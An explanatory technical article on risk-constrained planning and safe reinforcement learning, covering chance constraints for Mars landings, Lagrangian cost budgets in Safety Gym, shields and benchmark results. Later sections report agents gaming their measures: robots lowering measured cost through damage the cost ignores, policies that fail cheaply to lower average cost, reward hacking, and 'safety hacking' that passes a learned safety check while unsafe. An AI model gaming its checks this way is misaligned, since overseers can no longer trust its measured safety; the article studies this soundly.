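A spacecraft that lands on Mars has to steer itself because radio signals from Earth take too long to arrive. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, a signal took 14 minutes to travel between the planets, and the landing took 7. Mission managers often state the risk they will accept as a probability. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed, ground operators decided whether to correct the course once more by checking whether the chance of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

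Planners call a limit on the probability of failure a chance constraint. A risk budget instead limits an expected total. A large penalty for each failure, like the one for near collisions in ACAS X, doesn't set either limit. As Tech Briefs points out, a planner who picks an arbitrary penalty can't explicitly bound the probability of mission failure.

### Choosing where to land

In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) plan a Mars landing in three stages. At each stage, the lander can move its predicted landing point by a limited distance, and a random error then shifts the point.

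| Stage | Largest correction | Error (three standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering during atmospheric entry | 3,000 m | 500 m |
| Powered descent | 20 m | 10 m |
| Final hazard avoidance | 6 m | 2 m |

The state is the predicted landing point on a map of a real Martian site. The map covers 2 by 2 kilometres in cells of one metre, which gives four million states per stage. Rocks and steep slopes are out of bounds. After landing, the rover has to drive to a given number of science targets. The planner minimises the expected driving distance, subject to

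$$\Pr(x_1 \in X_1, \ldots, x_N \in X_N) \ge 1-\Delta,$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $X_k$ the set of permitted states and $\Delta$ the highest acceptable probability of failure.

An earlier paper by Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram, *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, treats the rover's drive as a fourth stage, so engineers can compare the benefit of a more accurate landing with that of a rover that can cross larger rocks. Nobody had reliable error probabilities for the two final landing stages, so the team assumed the worst possible error for those stages and used probabilities only for atmospheric entry.

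### Turning the limit into a sum

The backward recursion adds up numbers step by step, but the chance constraint applies to the whole run. Ono and colleagues bridge the gap with the union bound, also called Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Let $I_k$ be 1 if the state is out of bounds at step $k$ and 0 otherwise. Then

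$$\Pr(\text{out of bounds at any step}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{N}\Pr(x_k \notin X_k) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{N} I_k\Big].$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary expected accumulated risk, with a weight of 1 for each step out of bounds. If the planner keeps this risk below $\Delta$, the failure probability is below $\Delta$ too.

The two sides differ because the sum counts a run with two violations twice. For ten independent steps with equal risk, the figures are:

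| Risk per step | Sum | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.996% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% | 65% |

If each of ten steps has a 10% risk of failure, about one run in three succeeds, even though the risks sum to 1, which would mean certain failure. With larger risks, the sum exceeds 1 and can't be a probability.

### Finding the multiplier

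To enforce the limit, Ono and colleagues add a multiplier $\lambda$ to the cost for each step out of bounds. For a fixed $\lambda$, the recursion finds the policy with the lowest combined cost, and a second recursion computes that policy's risk sum. A higher $\lambda$ never leads to a higher risk sum, so the computer can search for the right value:

1. It sets $\lambda$ to zero. If the cheapest policy already meets the limit, the search ends.
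2. It minimises the risk sum alone. If even the lowest sum is above $\Delta$, no policy satisfies the constraint in this form.
3. Otherwise it starts with one value of $\lambda$ that is too low and one that is high enough, and narrows the interval with Brent's method, a standard way to find where a function crosses zero.
4. When the interval is small enough, it returns the policy for the upper value, which meets the limit.

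In 40 tests with randomly placed science targets, the search took 16 rounds and about three minutes on average. The multiplier serves the same purpose as the exchange rate for the welding cell, but here the computer derives it from $\Delta$. People only have to agree on an acceptable probability of failure, which is easier to discuss than an exchange rate.

For one set of targets, the method gave these results:

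| Limit $\Delta$ | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Risk of the chosen policy | Expected drive | Lander aims near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | 637.81 m | Target D |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.0160% | 644.82 m | Target E |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | Target E |

The terrain around target E has fewer obstacles. With a risk limit of 0.1%, the policy's risk is less than a sixth of the limit, because the best aim point switches from D to E when $\lambda$ reaches about 800, and no value of $\lambda$ gives a risk between those of D and E.

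A random choice between two policies could fill this gap, as it did for the welding cell. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) prove that the best policy under a chance constraint needs to mix at most two deterministic policies, with one random draw before the run starts to choose between them. The lander could use the first policy in the table with a probability of about 9% and the second one otherwise. This would meet the 0.1% limit and shorten the expected drive by about 0.6 metres, which is too little to justify choosing a Mars mission's policy at random.

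The table also seems to overstate how much driving the extra risk saves. The paper's cost map gives every hazard the same flat cost of $\lambda$, which suggests that a crashed lander adds no driving distance. If so, the average of 637.81 metres counts the roughly 1% of missions that crash as drives of zero. Dividing by the probability of a safe landing gives an average of about 644.2 metres for successful missions, compared with 644.9 metres under the 0.1% limit. Accepting about sixty times the risk would then shorten the average successful drive by less than a metre. Kuwata and colleagues avoid this distortion by averaging only over missions that succeed.

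Mission designers can also use the method to compare designs. For a Moon landing with a 10% risk limit, Ono and colleagues optimised the route from Earth as well. Slow routes allow a steeper approach, which shrinks the area where the lander might come down. Extending the permitted travel time from 10 to 100 days reduced the rover's expected drive from 676.5 to 648.5 metres.

### When the sum is too cautious

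To measure the effect of the union bound, Ono and colleagues used a simpler problem in which a vehicle crosses a grid with five obstacles in 50 steps. They simulated each policy 10,000 times.

| Limit | Simulated failure rate | Risk sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.05% | 8.70% |
| 1% | 0.81% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

In the first row, the search for $\lambda$ leaves more of the limit unused than the union bound does. The last row is based on only six failures, so the difference between 0.09% and 0.06% could be due to chance.

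The sum is therefore good enough if the limit is a few percent or less and failures at different steps are roughly independent. It then exceeds the true probability by at most about $\Delta^2/2$, or 0.005 percentage points for a limit of 1%. This error is on the safe side, which is useful when the probabilities are estimates.

Even with a small limit, the risk sum can far exceed the true failure probability if failures come in clusters. Suppose a rover has a 1% chance of sliding into a crater at step 11 of 50 and staying there. It then spends 40 steps out of bounds, so the risk sum is 0.4. With a limit of 5%, the planner would reject this route, although its true failure probability is 1%. Errors with a common cause have a similar effect. For example, if a misaligned map makes every step dangerous, the sum counts that one error many times. Schmid and colleagues note that the approximation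 is especially conservative over long horizons.

### Charging only for the first failure

In Kochenderfer's aircraft model, each near collision had a penalty of 1. The expected total penalty was exactly the probability of a near collision because an encounter can have at most one. If a run can fail more than once, the modeller can still get an exact probability by applying the penalty only the first time the run enters a failure state.

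Schmid and colleagues do this with a flag $b_k$ in the state. It starts at 1, changes to 0 when the run leaves the safe states, and never changes back. The charge at step $k$ is $b_{k-1}-b_k$, and the charges add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(b_{k-1}-b_k) = b_0-b_N = 1-b_N.$$

If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 10% chance of failure, the expected charge is 0.1 for the first step, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second and 0.081 for the third. The expected charge shrinks because only runs that have survived so far can fail. The ten charges add up to 0.65.

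The flag at most doubles the number of states. If every failure ends the mission, the model needs no flag, because the failure state itself records what happened. Because PRISM charges an action whatever its outcome, the modeller needs an extra step that records the failure. Here, `status` is 0 while the rover works, 1 when it has just failed and 2 from then on:

```
[record] status=1 -> (status'=2);

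rewards "failure"
  [record] true : 1;
endrewards
```

If all other commands require `status=0`, the total for `failure` over the whole run equals the failure probability.

This encoding does not penalize further damage after a first failure. That doesn't matter for a lander that has crashed, but if "failure" only means that a rover has left its approved corridor, the policy will then take the most efficient route to the goal, however many more hazards lie on it.

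### After a lucky or unlucky start

A mission-wide limit applies to the risk averaged over everything that might happen, so the acceptable risk can change during a mission. Suppose the limit is 5%, and there is a 10% chance of a dust storm in which even the safest plan fails 40% of the time. The storm accounts for four of the five percentage points. In clear weather, which has a 90% probability, the rover can take a risk of at most 1%/0.9, or about 1.1%. It may therefore have to refuse a 2% risk in clear weather even though the same limit allows a 40% risk in a storm.

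This is reasonable if the limit is set before launch and covers the whole mission. An operator watching the storm may still want a separate limit on the risk from then on, but no policy can meet a 5% limit once the storm has begun. A limit that must hold at every moment can therefore rule out missions whose overall risk is acceptable.

Replanning requires care for the same reason. If a rover survives the first half of its mission at a risk of 5% and then plans the second half with a fresh limit of 5%, the total risk is $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75%. The planner needs to carry over what remains of the original limit.

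Some policies that meet the limit are harder to defend. The best policy may choose actions that are likely to fail when all the safe ones do badly on the objective, which Schmid and colleagues call "controversial" for many applications. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A simulated robot must reach a target in 15 steps with a probability of at least 60%, using as little movement as possible. Under the standard policy, the robot gives up on many of its runs and stays near the start, which uses almost no movement. On the other runs, it takes a long, safe route.

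The alternative in the 2026 paper counts only the cost of successful runs. In one map with a narrow gap in the obstacle, the average costs were:

| Runs | Standard policy | Policy that counts only successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Failed | 0.68 | 6.75 |
| Successful | 16.23 | 14.31 |

Under the new policy, the robot fails by hitting something on the risky shortcut, not by staying at home. The standard policy has the lower average only because its failed runs add so little to it. This is a flaw in the objective rather than in the limit on the probability of failure. The same flaw appears to favor crashes in the Mars landing problem, since a crashed lander doesn't drive anywhere.

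If failed runs are left out of the average, the policy could lower its average cost by making high-cost runs fail. Schmid and colleagues therefore also allow the policy to leave out successful runs above a certain cost, as long as the remaining successful runs make up at least 60% of all runs. The state has to include the cost so far, which made their grid 225 times as large.

### Tree search with a learned predictor

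A recursion over every state becomes impractical for large problems. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) presents RAlph, an algorithm that explores only part of the model. Like the game-playing program AlphaZero, RAlph builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. A predictor trained on earlier runs estimates the payoff and the failure probability beyond the ends of the tree. RAlph then chooses action probabilities that maximise the estimated payoff while keeping the estimated risk within the limit.

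After each step, RAlph updates the limit. In the paper's example, the limit is 0.6 and the agent takes an action that destroys it half the time. If it survives and then fails with probability $r$, the total risk is $0.5 + 0.5r$, so $r$ can be at most 0.2. In general, the new limit is

$$\Delta' = \frac{\Delta - \text{risk from the other possible outcomes}}{\text{probability of the outcome that occurred}}.$$

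The calculation for clear weather above follows the same rule. RAlph estimates the risk from the other outcomes by assuming that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in them. If no action seems to meet the limit, RAlph raises the limit to the lowest risk it can find.

Brázdil and colleagues tested RAlph on mazes in which a robot collects gold and may be destroyed by traps. In one maze, with the probability of failure limited to 10%, an earlier tree-search method without a predictor failed in 65% of runs and RAlph in 0.1%. In the largest maze, which has about 6.5 million states, RAlph's average payoff was 1,270 with a limit of zero. With a limit of 10%, the average rose to 1,311 and RAlph failed in 6.2% of runs. Without a limit, the average fell to 1,276, probably because the search had to cover more of the maze.

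RAlph can't guarantee that it meets the limit, since its risk estimates may be wrong. It met the limit consistently in the tests, but sometimes narrowly. In the smallest maze, it failed in 9.4% of 1,000 runs with a limit of 10%, which is too close to the limit to show that the true failure rate is below it.

### Shields that allow some risk

An engineer can use a shield instead of planning the whole mission. The shield checks each action an agent proposes and replaces those that are too dangerous. Classical shields ensure that the agent never reaches a failure state, so they block almost everything if every useful action carries some small risk. Some later shields block an action only if it raises the failure probability by more than a set amount. But small increases can add up, so these shields can't guarantee a limit on the failure probability over the whole run.

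Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, therefore track the risk that the agent has already incurred. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest achievable failure probability from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the lowest one after the agent takes action $a$ there. The incurred risk after $t$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big[Q(s_k,a_k)-V(s_k)\big],$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the events up to step $k$, given the agent's choices. Each term is the failure probability that the agent added by not choosing the safest action.

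In one example, the agent passes three places. At each of the first two, it can choose between a safe action and one with a 10% chance of failure. At the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. With a limit of 20%, the agent can add at most 0.10 to the minimum risk of 0.10. If it takes the risky action at the first place, the lowest achievable risk becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. This adds 0.09, so the shield allows the action. A second risky action would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, bringing the total added risk to 0.171, so the shield blocks it. If the agent had chosen the safe action first, the shield would have allowed the risky one at the second place.

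This bookkeeping works here because all surviving runs follow the same path. It fails when chance decides between several paths. Suppose the limit on the probability of failure is 50%, and the agent reaches one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has one safe action and one that leads to certain failure. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both always fails. In either room, the shield can't distinguish between these agents because it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room.

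Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always enforce the limit on every agent while leaving every safe agent alone. A shield that tracks incurred risk assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on other paths. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it lets the unsafe agent fail in both rooms. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other paths and enforces the limit, but it was overly conservative in the team's tests.

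They solve this by deciding in advance where the agent may take risks, for example by allowing the fatal action only in the first room. The program starts from a classical shield and goes through recorded choices one at a time. It permits a choice only if the most dangerous agent that could pass the shield would still meet the limit. An online version starts without records and adds permissions between runs. It must not add them during a run, or it could permit the fatal action in whichever room the agent enters.

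The team tested these shields on a simulated delivery drone that ignored safety and crashed in 24% of runs without a shield:

| Shield | Failures, 5% limit | Actions allowed, 5% limit | Failures, 20% limit | Actions allowed, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 21% | 0% | 21% |
| Fixed allowance per action | 0.1% | 21% | 24% | 100% |
| New, online | 4.9% | 25% | 16% | 54% |
| New, from recorded runs | 5.0% | 26% | 20% | 66% |

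The new shields allow more actions than the classical one and still meet both limits. But when a drone chose its actions at random, they allowed no more actions than the classical shield, probably because random runs rarely repeat the recorded choices.

*RECREG* (2026) divides up the limit differently, giving each step its own risk budget. Its shield allows an action only if a safe backup policy could take over afterwards with a failure probability within that step's budget. By the union bound, the whole run meets the limit if the budgets add up to no more than the limit. For a mission without a fixed end, the budgets could halve at every step, but a 1% limit would then leave only about one in 100,000 for the tenth step. The shield in *ProSh* (2025) instead records the remaining budget as part of the state, though it limits an expected discounted cost rather than a probability of failure.

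Heck and colleagues assume that the shield is given every transition probability, so a hazard missing from the model, such as the second operator in the welding cell, can't cause the shield to block an action.

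## Simulated robots that learn under a cost budget

The shields and planners above need a model with known transition probabilities, which often doesn't exist. A reinforcement learning program starts without one. It learns by trying actions, including dangerous ones, and gradually favours those that earn more reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated obstacle courses for measuring how much harm this learning involves and how well different methods limit it.

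*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes the 18 courses, which combine three tasks, three robots and two densities of obstacles. The tasks are to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target. The robots are Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. They have to avoid hazard zones on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. The simulator rearranges the layout before each episode, so a robot can't memorise a route.

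At every step, the simulator returns a reward for progress and a separate cost. The cost is 1 if the robot is doing anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so touching two vases at once still gives a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the budget of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Every unsafe step therefore has a risk weight of 1, whatever the robot hits.

### The constrained MDP and its linear program

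A constrained MDP has one total to maximise and limits on others. Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference. With reward $r$, cost $c$ and budget $B$, the problem is

$$\max_\sigma\; \mathbb{E}^\sigma\Big[\sum_i r(s_i,a_i)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}^\sigma\Big[\sum_i c(s_i,a_i)\Big] \le B.$$

If the transition probabilities are known, a computer can solve this as a linear program, as Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. The unknowns are the numbers $x(s,a)$, which measure how often a run takes action $a$ in state $s$ on average, with later steps discounted by $d$. Every expected total is then a weighted sum:

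$$\max_{x\ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le B.$$

The frequencies must also fit the model. A run can be in a state only because it started there or arrived from another step, so for every state $s'$

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + d\sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a),$$

where $\mu(s')$ is the probability that the run starts in $s'$. The policy then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $x(s,b)$ over all actions $b$.

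For example, in its two passes, the cart from the first section meets a person 0.4 times on average and an empty aisle 1.6 times. It should always go fast when the aisle is empty. If $x$ is the average number of fast passes near a person, the risk is $10x + 3(0.4-x) = 1.2 + 7x$ and the output is $9.2 + 2x$. A budget of 2 gives $x \approx 0.114$ and an output of 9.43. The cart therefore goes fast near a person with probability $x/0.4 = 2/7$, the same answer as before.

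As in the welding cell, the best policy may have to choose at random. The best policy can also depend on where other runs start. In Szepesvári's example, only the first step counts. A run that starts on the right earns one credit. A run that starts on the left can stay, or it can use one credit to move right for a reward. On average, runs must earn at least as many credits as they use. If 80% of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right in 25% of those runs. If 60% start on the left, it moves right in 67% of them, even though a robot on the left has the same options in both cases.

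### A price that follows the budget

The linear program needs an unknown for every pair of state and action. That is impossible for robots with continuous sensor readings, so learning programs usually apply the Lagrangian method. It replaces the budget with a price $\lambda$ per unit of cost and scores a policy by

$$J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - B),$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the average reward and cost per episode. The program improves the policy for the current price, then changes the price. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library, gives the update as

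$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c - B)\big).$$

The price rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast. Take a starting price of 1 and a step size of 0.035, the settings in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025). With a budget of 25 and invented costs, three updates look like this:

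| Update | Average cost per episode | Change in price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.035 × 35 = 1.225 | 2.225 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.035 × 15 = 0.525 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.035 × (−10) = −0.35 | 2.40 |

Suppose a shortcut through a hazard zone earns 5 extra units of reward and adds 2 units of cost. It is worth taking while the penalty per unit of cost is below 2.5. The robot therefore still takes it after the first update, avoids it after the second, and has a reason to return to it after the third.

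The planner for the Mars landing adjusted its multiplier in a similar way, but it could compute each policy's risk from the model. A learning program has to estimate the cost from recent episodes, and it changes the multiplier before the policy has fully adapted to the previous value.

### What the first tests achieved

Ray and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which both limit how much the policy changes in each update. In their basic form, they ignore the cost. The team also tested a Lagrangian version of each, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update to keep the policy within the budget. The table shows averages over all 18 courses, with three training runs per course and PPO's result set to 1:

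| Method | Reward | Excess over the budget | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The Lagrangian methods removed almost all of the excess cost but lost two thirds or more of the reward. CPO kept more reward but stayed well over the budget, which contradicted an earlier study by its developers. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors in CPO.

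Results also varied by robot. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of PPO's reward with Point but only 5% with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian got no reward with Doggo. Doggo had learned to walk with the same algorithms when there was no budget. A robot that accomplishes nothing can still stay within its budget, so its cost is hard to interpret without its reward.

### The case for a budget

OpenAI illustrates the choice between a budget and a penalty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine too low, the car earns more by driving recklessly. With a budget, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

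Ray and colleagues object to a fixed penalty mainly because the designer can't tell before training how safe it will make the robot, and because a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't limit the harm done during training. They also argue that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which a lower cost brings no useful benefit, which a budget can express. They expect costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

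Later experiments support the first objection. Spoor and colleagues trained robots on eight tasks, using 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10, and the weight that matched a given budget varied widely between tasks. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the highest tested weight that preserved at least 75% of the reward ranged from 1 to 30 across five tasks.

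Choosing a budget still requires knowing how much reward it gives up. When Spoor and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 25 with the plain Lagrange multiplier update, the reward rose from 6.6 to 22.8 in the Point Goal task but stayed at about 42 in Point Circle. They recommend testing each task with several budgets, and publish a list.

### The case for a single reward

The opposing view is based on the reward hypothesis of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this is true exactly when the designer's preferences between possible outcomes, including random mixtures of them, satisfy the four classic axioms of rational choice and a fifth about timing.

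Budgets can violate the axiom of independence, which holds that if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option should not reverse the preference. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small abstract example, and it also happens with the cart. With a risk budget of 2, slowing down for people (output 9.2, risk 1.2) is better than always going fast (output 10, risk 4), because going fast is over budget. Suppose a coin toss leaves the cart parked on half of all days. Averaged over all days, always going fast now has an output of 5 and a risk of 2, which is within budget, and slowing down has an output of 4.6 and a risk of 0.6. Going fast becomes the better choice, although nothing has changed on the days when the cart runs.

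A supporter of single rewards can conclude that a budget on average cost is not a coherent goal. Few safety engineers would let a robot speed past people on some days because it stayed parked on others.

Szepesvári proves that no fixed penalty on risk can reproduce the budget when the best policy has to be random. At the cart's break-even penalty of 2/7, going fast and slowing down near a person score equally, so an optimiser may return either, with a total risk of 4 or 1.2 but not the budgeted 2. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) also counts constrained MDPs among the problems that a fixed reward on states and actions can't express.

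These results are compatible because they describe the same property of budgets. A designer with consistent preferences could use a single reward, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing it. But to use the procedure, the designer has to decide between options such as a guaranteed small delay and a small chance of an injury. Designers often choose a budget because they can't make such decisions.

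The conflict also arises only for limits on averages. A single reward can discourage individual episodes from exceeding a limit, for example with a large penalty for every episode whose cost passes 25, but the state then has to include the cost so far.

### Costs run up during training

A budget on the final policy does not limit the harm done while the robot learns, so Ray and colleagues also measured the average cost per step over all of training. The Lagrangian methods reduced this average to about a quarter of PPO's.

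The total number of unsafe steps is still large. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, so even if every episode met the budget exactly, Point would take 250,000 unsafe steps and Doggo 2.5 million. This is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable on a factory floor. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods that don't store past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies nevertheless compare only the final policies.

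Some methods restrict the learning itself. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Jansen, 2016) considers a robot that shares a room with a randomly moving janitor. The planner has a model of how the janitor moves, but not of how much energy the robot uses on each kind of floor. It computes a set of strategies that are safe enough, and the robot then learns its energy use while keeping to that set. Like a shield, this method needs a model of the danger.

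*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead requires a policy that is known to be safe, even if it is inefficient. During each episode, the program adds up the cost so far and cautiously estimates how much more the safe policy would add. If 14 units of a 25-unit budget are used and the safe policy would add at most 8, the robot can keep experimenting. Once the sum would exceed the budget, the safe policy takes over. Under the method's assumptions, every training episode meets the constraint with high probability. An earlier method, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), met a limit of 20 in every episode on two Safety Gym courses.

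### Swings around the budget

In the example with three updates of the Lagrange multiplier, the robot gave up a shortcut and then had a reason to return to it. Szepesvári simulated this problem in its simplest form, with one state and two actions. The program has to take one of the actions at least half the time and would otherwise never take it. If the policy adapts quickly and the multiplier slowly, as in most published methods, the multiplier settles at the right value but the policy keeps swinging between always and never taking the action, so a converged multiplier doesn't prove that the policy has converged. If the multiplier adapts faster than the policy, the policy slowly settles at the right value, but the multiplier doesn't settle.

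In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed borrowing a remedy from industrial control, the PID controller. The plain update responds only to the excess cost that has built up over time. A PID update also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,e_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\delta_k\big),$$

where $e_k$ is the current excess over the budget, $I_k$ the accumulated excess and $\delta_k$ the latest rise in cost. The three constants $K$ set how strongly each one counts.

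Spoor and colleagues compared both updates and a well-chosen fixed price on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced. It also includes tasks in which a robot has to run fast without breaking a speed limit. They used eight tasks with two budgets each and ten training runs for every combination. Counting the results in which the average cost met the budget gives:

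| How the price is set | Budgets met, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Plain update | 12 |
| PID update | 9 |
| Fixed price | 9 |

In Point Goal with a budget of 25, every method exceeded the budget, but the fixed penalty and the plain update did so only narrowly, with costs of about 25.5, compared with 30.8 for PID. The experiments used only one PID setting, with the term for rising cost switched off, so a better-tuned version might do well. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It reduced the swings in simulation but has not yet been applied to real robots.

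Some training runs can exceed the budget even when the average meets it. In Point Circle, the plain update had an average cost of 19.9 with a standard deviation of 7.7 between runs, so a run one standard deviation above average would have a cost of 27.6, over the limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should therefore train with a stricter budget than the one they need to meet.

### Bad episodes within an acceptable mean

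A policy with a mean cost of 25 could spend 25 steps of every episode in a hazard zone. It could also have 39 clean episodes and then spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in one. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, therefore report the share of episodes without any violation alongside the mean cost. Dividing the mean by the share of the remaining episodes shows how bad those are:

| Task | Method | Episodes without violation | Mean cost | Mean cost of the other episodes |
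|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 22 | 157 |
| Point Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 17 | 81 |
| Point Goal | SB-TRPO | 68% | 18 | 56 |

The policies in the top row would meet the usual budget of 25 on average, but the mean cost over one-seventh of the episodes is more than six times that budget. Part of this variation comes from differences between the five training runs, whose mean costs had a standard deviation of 37. Some runs probably produced a bad policy and others a good one, which the average also hides. In the two rows for Point Goal, the mean costs are almost equal, but SB-TRPO has violations in more episodes, and they are milder. Which is safer depends on whether a long stay in a hazard zone is worse than several short ones. Tail averages, which the next section covers, would reveal the severe episodes.

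The mean remains the standard measure. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still applies the limit of 25 and describes Safety-Gymnasium as designed around budgets for expected total cost.

Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive budget makes no sense if any violation is a catastrophe, so they trained all methods with a budget of zero. When they raised it to 15, the established methods became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little extra reward.

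When the budget is zero, the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall, because cost is never negative. The result therefore depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. *AutoCost* (2023) reports that two methods with a budget of zero still violated it after training. The paper attributes this to the design of the cost signal and finds that adding a more frequent signal helps.

Learning programs can also become too cautious. In an example by Wagner and colleagues, a robot can earn a reward by entering a second room, where a wrong action may cause harm. At first, the robot sometimes takes the wrong action there, so entering more often would raise the cost, and CPO with a budget of zero never makes the robot more likely to enter. A robot that starts by entering 30% of the time never enters more often, although it could always enter safely once it had learned the right action.

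The paper's own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only part of the largest possible cost reduction (75% in the main tests), so the rest of the update can go towards increasing reward. With SB-TRPO, 99% of episodes had no violation in Car Circle, compared with 68% in Point Goal and 66% in Car Goal, which are harder. CPO reached 86% and 82% on those two harder tasks, but with negative rewards. No method made useful progress on them while staying close to perfectly safe.

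### Lower measured cost without more safety

A robot can also lower its cost by doing damage or taking risks that the cost doesn't count. The easier Goal courses in Safety Gym contain a vase that the robot can hit at no cost. If the shortest way around a hazard zone leads through the vase, a robot that takes that route has a lower cost but breaks more. The cost also depends on how many steps the robot spends in a zone, so crossing at twice the speed halves the cost, although it might be more dangerous.

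What counts as safe depends on the cost formula. According to *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), the cost in Safety-Gymnasium's easier Goal task depends on distance instead of being 0 or 1. A budget of 25 therefore doesn't mean 25 unsafe steps, and results from the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

Wagner and colleagues' results show that a lower cost doesn't always mean fewer violations. In a swimming task with a speed limit, an established method called CUP had a mean cost of 0.14, compared with 0.87 for SB-TRPO. But CUP broke the limit in 10% of its episodes, and SB-TRPO in 2%. CUP's violations may have been milder, so this doesn't show that it exploited the measure. The aircraft logic's split advisories, which cost slightly less than direct reversals, are a more likely example of exploitation.

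Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that a budget only moves the problem from the reward to the cost function, where designers can also make mistakes. They reply that programs can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they can rewards, and conjecture that separating costs from rewards makes safety rules easier to learn. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that the reward still needs checking, since an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a flawed reward.

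Learned costs have the same weakness. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines "safety hacking" as producing an output, or a whole agent run, that passes a learned safety check but is unsafe.

Safety Gym's standard scores can't detect such behaviour, because the same cost is used to train and evaluate the robot. An engineer would need a separate measure that isn't used in training. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, has such a measure, called a hidden performance score. In Safety Gym, the engineer could count how often the robot hits the free vase and check whether that number rises as the measured cost falls.

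## A drone mission whose average misleads

A mean can hide a few very bad runs, as it did for some of the simulated robots. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone mission that uses 7.51 units of energy on average, although few flights use about that much.

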